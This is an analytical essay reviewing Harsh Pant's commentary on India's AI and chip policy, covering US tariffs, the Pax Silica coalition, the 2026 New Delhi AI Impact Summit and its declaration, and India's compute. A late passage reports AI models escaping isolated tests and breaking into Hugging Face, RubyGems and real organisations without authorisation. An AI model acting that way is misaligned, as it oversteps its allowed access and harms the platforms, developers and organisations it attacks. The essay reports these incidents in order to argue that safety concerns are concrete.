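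The contest is real, but the blocs are much less solid than the Cold War analogy implies. He and Heeks find that even Japan and South Korea, which are American treaty allies, seem reluctant to fully back coercive measures such as export controls on Chinese companies. A South Korean presidential adviser has promoted the country's AI industry to states wary of both superpowers. ORF Middle East's *Global South in the Crossfire* likewise describes the United States and China as competing to shape the conditions in which other countries trade and invest, rather than simply decoupling. If America's treaty allies have room to hedge, India should have more because it is not bound by such an alliance.

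### The tariff dispute of 2025

In February 2025 Trump and Narendra Modi launched TRUST, the successor to iCET, and named semiconductors as a core area (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). By late August Trump had imposed a 50 per cent tariff on Indian goods, half of it a penalty for India's purchases of Russian oil. RSIS's *India's Pursuit of Economic Resilience in the Age of Trump* (2025) describes US-India relations as being at their lowest point in almost two decades. On 28 August Pant and Vivek Mishra published a commentary, "From Trust To Tariffs" (listed in ORF's *Economy and Growth*).

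Chips at first escaped the tariffs, and in April the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought an American investigation into chip imports might work to India's advantage. In early September, Trump renewed a threat of 100 per cent tariffs on imported semiconductors. Pacific Forum (2025), an American research institute, warned that this could disrupt one of the recent successes in relations between India and the United States. Trump's involvement in the India–Pakistan conflict in May had already revived Indian suspicions of an American tilt towards Pakistan. The relationship was less secure than Pant and Lall had suggested a year earlier.

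Raja Mohan nevertheless finds that technological cooperation kept its momentum throughout. The two countries kept working together on chips despite a bitter quarrel over trade, which is good evidence for issue-based alignment. The oil penalty shows the limits of this approach, because India can keep its dealings with Russia separate from its dealings with the United States only if Washington is willing to treat them separately too, and in August 2025 it was not. Pant presents issue-based alignment as a choice for New Delhi, but it also depends on the stronger partner.

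India meanwhile improved its relations with China. Scroll.in lists progress on visas and direct flights, purchases of critical Chinese equipment and Modi's visit to Tianjin for a regional summit. Jabin Jacob, interviewed by Scroll.in, was tempted to call it a "timepass reset", one that fills time without settling much. Even this limited improvement gave India some of the flexibility that Pant expects it to preserve.

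### Pax Silica

On 11 December 2025 the Trump administration launched Pax Silica, a coalition on supply chains for minerals, chips and AI. RSIS's *The Future of India-US Tech Supply Chain Security Cooperation* counts eight countries at the launch and four more that made guest contributions. India was in neither group. National Herald's *Why India has no place in the ‘Pax Silica’ order* attributed India's exclusion more to a lack of trust than a lack of ability, arguing that Washington wanted partners that would tie their industrial strategies to its own.

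That explanation soon looked too strong. The new American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced that India would be invited to join Pax Silica, and it joined on 20 February 2026. Onmanorama's *India joins US-led Pax Silica amid push for stronger bilateral ties* (2026) reports that Gor and Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian cabinet minister, attended the signing, and lists the other members, including Japan, South Korea, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, had half expected India to join, but not so quickly.

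Raja Mohan describes Pax Silica as a practical coalition to secure quartz, polysilicon and critical minerals, with no authority above its member states. India also signed an AI Opportunity Partnership with the United States, which he expects to ease India's shortage of compute and reverse the effect of Biden's cap. Washington had commercial reasons too, as Trump had ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to promote exports of the whole "American AI stack", from chips and servers to models and security software. A country that buys the whole stack from one supplier gets working AI sooner but finds it harder to switch later.

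Indian opinion was divided. *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Coalition To Secure Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Ahmad, 2026) reports that China opposed India's entry, that India defended it as a way to secure key technologies and that some experts urged caution. Bhushan, in *Pax Silica insurance at the cost of strategic autonomy*, argues that the founding members agreed to align their technology with American standards and oversight, so India will now exercise its autonomy within the coalition's rules. Pacific Forum's *India must remain strategically autonomous in the Pax Silica framework* (2026) calls India's new position "selective technological alignment" and considers joining on unequal terms the greatest risk.

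Bhushan's conclusion seems premature. Takshashila Institution's *India Formally Joins the Pax Silica* (2026) found the coalition's fact sheet "heavy on announcements and light on executable policy", so the coalition does not yet have rules that could confine its members. The danger is what members may later ask of each other. The Carnegie Endowment's May 2026 analysis lists the two countries' export control regimes among the unresolved problems in chip cooperation, along with the lack of a clear economic case for it. If Washington wanted India to keep Chinese machinery out of its new chip plants, or to restrict Indian sales to China, alignment on one issue would extend to much of India's trade. Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026) calls the pact "a new dilemma" for India.

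Pant's NDTV article came out three days before the signing, and he does not seem to have published a verdict on Pax Silica since. His formula is consistent with the decision, because India joined a coalition on chips and minerals without promising to support Washington on anything else, but it would also have been consistent with a refusal. His defence of delay over 5G had the same weakness. The formula would be stronger if it specified which concessions India should not make, such as letting another government decide which models Indian companies may run.

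### Indian policy in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 Jaishankar told the Global Technology Summit that AI would reshape the global order, making national capabilities and trusted partnerships crucial, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026). Two days later, the Hindustan Times editorial *Navigating an era of tech disruption* (2026) recommended that India become a dependable supplier where it is strong and work with trusted countries that lead in frontier technology. It pointed to the relationship with the United States, Pax Silica, the Quad, Europe, Japan and South Korea.

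This is close to what Pant wrote in February, which suggests that he judged the direction of policy well. It also shows how narrow the choice of partners has become, since China is absent from the list and most of the countries on it are American allies. Spreading purchases among them would protect India if one company failed or one government lost interest. But it might do little if the United States cut off supplies, because the chip controls that Pant and Mankikar described in January 2025 already apply to goods made abroad with American technology. If the United States applied such a rule to India, South Korean or Japanese suppliers might have to follow it too.

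## 2026: the New Delhi summit and the rules for AI

A country that must import its advanced chips can still help write the rules for AI. Pant and his ORF colleague Shairee Malhotra took up that possibility after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, in ORF's *Paris and Delhi* (2025), a commentary first published in the Hindustan Times. They present a new India–France AI Roadmap as a joint path to responsible AI and an attempt to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

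Pant and Malhotra acknowledge that France and India regulate AI differently. France follows the European Union's AI Act, which sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. They call it the world's most comprehensive and stringent AI law. India worries that heavy regulation would stifle innovation. They think Indian debates nevertheless show a willingness to balance innovation with safety and individual rights, and they recommend the European model as "a useful case study".

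The article ends by suggesting that the partnership as a whole, including defence, trade and nuclear power, could be "a third way" through the rivalry between the United States and China. A year later, in his NDTV article, Pant applied a similar idea to AI, writing that India and France were seeking a "middle path" that protects democratic values and keeps both countries competitive. Nearly all governments would say they want both, so the idea would be more useful if he explained where this path lies between a binding European law and India's lighter approach.

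Emmanuel Macron's visit to India in February 2026 did not settle that. The joint statement from PMIndia (2026) upgraded relations to a "Special Global Strategic Partnership", and NDTV reported that the two leaders reaffirmed a shared vision of "secure, trustworthy, and people-centric AI". Pant wrote afterwards in *India-France Relations* that their long-term roadmap could become a template for middle powers if backed by political will. The best evidence for this comes from defence, where he and Malhotra had found France less hesitant than other countries to transfer technology to India. They gave no comparable example for AI.

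### The case for "impact"

Pant (2026) set out his main views on AI governance in *The AI Impact Summit 2026*, a commentary published in the Indian newspaper The Telegraph on 17 February, the same day as his NDTV article. He writes that New Delhi wants to move the global conversation from "abstract anxieties about safety and competitive advantage" to "who benefits, who is excluded, and who sets the rules".

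Much of the article reports the government's aims. India built the summit around People, Planet and Progress, and seven themes called Chakras, including safe and trustworthy AI. The government hoped to help write global standards instead of only applying them. Pant says the government believes India has enough influence to do this, with over three million AI professionals and the world's third-largest startup ecosystem.

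Other passages give his own judgement. He says the design is "neither accidental nor merely rhetorical", that having a host from the Global South matters, and that India has reason to move early because "norm-setting moments are rare". He clearly approves of the project, though he leaves open whether it will work. He also cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on India's potential as a "full-stack AI leader", meaning one strong at every level of the technology. Altman's view is weak evidence, because OpenAI had business in India. Tata Consultancy Services announced at the summit that it would build a one-gigawatt data centre with OpenAI.

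Pant contrasts New Delhi with earlier summits that, in his view, gave priority to frontier models (the most capable ones) and existential risk. That description fits Bletchley Park in 2023 much better than Paris in 2025, which he and Malhotra had described as an effort to develop AI for the public good. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India essay collection, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count the references to AI safety in each summit's declaration. The number fell from 15 at Bletchley to 14 at Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi, so India completed a shift that was already well under way.

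His most practical argument is for "small AI", meaning affordable systems that work in several languages and with poor internet connections. He thinks these systems challenge the assumption that innovation requires enormous compute. Singh and colleagues describe a good example, Adalat AI, which Indian courts use. African courts are now piloting it because their legal systems share a common-law history with India's and the tool needs few resources. However, small AI does not end dependence, because developers often make small systems by adapting larger ones that someone else trained.

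Pant also sees India as a bridge, both between Western innovators and countries that need to put AI to use, and between the American and Chinese approaches. He calls this a "third way" that reflects "strategic autonomy without isolation". But Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy chief, also used the term "strategic autonomy" at the summit, telling governments that American technology could help them achieve it, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). If buying American chips and models counts as autonomy, the term excludes very little. India's entry into Pax Silica that week also made it harder to present the country as midway between Washington and Beijing.

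Pant admits in the article that India has modest compute and depends on foreign chips, which complicates any claim to technological sovereignty. He adds that the country has yet to show that it can deal with biased algorithms in a very diverse society or put its data protection law into effect. He argues that India needs coherent regulation at home if it wants to champion trustworthy AI abroad.

### What the declaration says

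The New Delhi Declaration commits its endorsers to very little, and none of its provisions are binding. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its endorsers mostly "take note of" or "recognize" things such as a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful AI projects called the Global AI Impact Commons, and a set of shared testing tools called the Trusted AI Commons.

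The text lists 92 endorsers, made up of 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Earlier reports gave lower figures. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported 88 as the summit closed, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91 on 24 February. The list includes the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran but not Nigeria, South Africa or Pakistan, a notable gap for a summit meant to amplify the Global South.

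The declaration covers who benefits in more detail than Pant's other two questions. It endorses affordable access, training and open-source applications "where appropriate". It contains almost nothing on who sets the rules. On security, it relies on "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks" but does not specify who decides what is appropriate. The declaration contains no standards, so although India wrote much of the agenda, it has not yet become the co-author of global standards that Pant says it wants to be.

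Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Indian company Sarvam, made separate voluntary commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI serves poorly. These commitments are more specific than the declaration. Good usage data would help governments see which jobs AI is changing, and outsiders can check whether a company has published any.

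### Follow-through

Pant wrote that the summit's lasting effect would depend "less on summit communiqués and more on sustained follow-through". There had been some follow-through by the end of April, when Carnegie India published its essays. The Impact Commons described each project's results, costs and staffing needs in a standard format, so that officials elsewhere could judge whether to copy it. But the Commons still needed a permanent institution, stable funding and someone to keep it up to date. Singh and colleagues also recommend adding projects that failed. Their caution is more credible because they have some stake in the Commons, since Carnegie India advised the working group that created it.

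Only 25 countries and organisations had signed the charter on access, although all 92 endorsers of the declaration took note of it. This suggests many governments were happy to praise wider access without signing even a non-binding document about it.

The summit also brought more than $200 billion in investment announcements. Reliance, ORF's largest donor, pledged $110 billion over seven years and the Adani group pledged $100 billion by 2035, so two Indian conglomerates account for roughly the whole sum. Most of that money is years away. Seth (2026) reports in *AGI* that Modi made the next large promise in August, when he announced a plan to train ten million young Indians in AI within a year. It is too early to judge that plan, but its deadline will make it easier to test than anything in the declaration.

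### Success or wasted chance?

Singh and colleagues see the declaration as proof that a Global South country can set the terms of a major international discussion and win broad support for them. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris statement, endorsed New Delhi's. Brookings thinks this may show some American openness to voluntary cooperation, even though Kratsios told the summit that his government would "totally reject" global governance of AI.

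James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist, considers the summit a wasted chance. In CircleID's *AI*, he points out that the declaration never mentions the Global South or developing countries and contains nothing on technology transfer, compulsory licensing of models, the market power of large technology companies or payment for data taken from poorer countries. He objects that it gives the United Nations no central role and promotes governance shared between states and companies, which he thinks favours whoever has the most money. Görgen says Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was reluctant to sign for similar reasons.

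Görgen is right about the text, and his criticism is awkward for Pant, who expected India to amplify voices from Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. But he underestimates how much support India would have lost by insisting on binding terms. Washington would almost certainly have refused to sign a declaration that included compulsory licensing, and such a rule would have little effect without the country where most of the leading developers are based. India could have sought firmer commitments from a smaller group of countries, such as buying compute together or sharing the cost of testing models. It chose broad agreement instead, and favourable readings of the declaration give too little weight to how easy it was to sign.

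Görgen also contrasts this empty declaration with Pax Silica, which he calls a concrete agreement that will decide who gets advanced chips. He overstates the difference, since Pax Silica also began with more announcements than policy.

### India's compute and models in late 2026

India's compute was still modest by international standards in late 2026. At the summit the government set a target of 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors) by the end of the year. Prabhu and Mathur (2026), in *India’s AI opportunity lies beyond the race for bigger models*, cite reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 to train a single model, GPT-6 Astra, though the comparison is rough because GPUs differ in power.

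Prabhu and Mathur conclude that India should take part in the race but gains little by coming second. They want more research into how the human brain learns so much from so few examples on about 20 watts of power. That research is worth pursuing, but it would not ease India's shortage of compute in the next few years. Amitabh Kant, a former head of the government's policy think tank, says India can become an AI power without building the largest models, according to Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race*. Both positions are close to Pant's defence of small AI.

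India has its own model developers, including Sarvam, which signed the company commitments in February and won its agreement with the armed forces in October. But that month CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reported that India was not yet pushing the frontier of AI.

Data centre capacity is growing faster. It reached about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025, four times the 2020 level, and forecasts put it at 9 gigawatts by 2030. India still has only about 3 per cent of the world's data centre capacity, though it generates nearly 20 per cent of the world's data. A long tax holiday for cloud companies that use Indian facilities should help. The growth will reduce dependence less than one might expect from these figures, because a foreign company that owns a data centre in India, such as the $15 billion AI hub Google plans in Visakhapatnam, still decides who can use it and for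 what.

The data-centre boom is also relevant to Pant's demand for coherent regulation at home. India endorsed voluntary principles on energy-efficient AI at the summit, but it requires less of its own developers than it promised other countries. A company can build an Indian data centre without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment, and the government's efficiency guidelines carry no penalties. Most of the centres are in five of the country's most water-scarce cities.

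Another of the Carnegie India essays discusses how India could turn its assets into leverage, a question Pant left open. It recommends that India find bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and build capacity that it could use in negotiations, in areas such as packaging and testing processors. Micron's assembly and testing plant in Gujarat is a start. The plan gives India leverage only if customers would struggle to get the same work done elsewhere, and so far they have other options.

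### "Abstract anxieties"

Pant writes that New Delhi wanted to leave behind "abstract anxieties", a phrase that is his own and that he does not question. He applies it to competitive advantage as well as safety, which is odd because he treats competition between states as central in his NDTV article of the same day. He also warns there of cyber warfare, autonomous weapons, disinformation and unemployment, so he takes the dangers of AI seriously when people or states use it against others. He does not discuss AI systems that cause harm by acting in ways their developers never intended.

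India has a good case for putting access and jobs first. Hundreds of millions of Indians could benefit from better teaching, medical advice or public services in their own language, and the country has little influence over how American and Chinese companies train frontier models. Seth says an AI tutoring programme backed by the government's policy think tank has already reached more than 285,000 students in four states. The analysts CNA interviewed in October, when calls for a slowdown were growing, still thought wider adoption and its consequences were India's more immediate concern. An official would probably help more people by spending the year on access and jobs than on a treaty that Washington would reject.

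But the events of 2026 made safety much less abstract. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026), an opinion article in The Pioneer, lists several incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. Programmers around the world rely on such platforms, so a failure at a frontier laboratory can harm countries that have no such laboratory.

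That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, as Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reported. MK noted that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. But the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, recognised AI's risks in the declaration from their New Delhi meeting without proposing any restraint on frontier development. MK wanted India to press for a temporary pause that outsiders could verify, with independent evaluators inside the companies and agreed capability levels that would trigger more tests or a halt. He also warned that a pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead.

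Other Indian commentary made similar arguments. *The door is open* (Hindustan Times, 2026) urged India to use legislation to shape AI safety. *Ahimsa against extinction* (Business Standard, 2026), named for the Indian principle of non-violence, argued that the country "cannot be a bystander to superintelligence".

It would be unfair to blame Pant for not predicting in February what happened in July, but "abstract" was a poor description even at the time. Brookings reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, presented the International AI Safety Report at the New Delhi summit, and that the report's findings on how to test models and reduce their risks were notably concrete. The summit's working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed a shared repository of testing methods for the Global South.

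Access and safety also conflict less than Pant's contrast implies. The more Indian hospitals, banks and courts rely on models from abroad, the more India needs to know how those models fail. It now depends largely on foreign companies and institutes to find out. Singh and colleagues suggest that the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, discuss an international body, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit models independently and give developing countries access to auditing tools. Pant's question about who sets the rules also applies to safety, since somebody has to decide when a model is safe enough to release.

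He does not seem to have written about that decision, about catastrophic risk from AI, or about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. NDTV's list of his columns from June 2025 to May 2026 includes one on AI in Chinese disinformation, written with Atul Kumar, but none on loss of control or catastrophic risk. The list is incomplete and ends before the July incidents, so he may have addressed them elsewhere. His colleagues at ORF were writing about safety policy earlier. ORF's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists a March 2025 article by Siddharth Yadav, "AI safety on the chopping block", on how rivalry between the United States and China was changing regulation.
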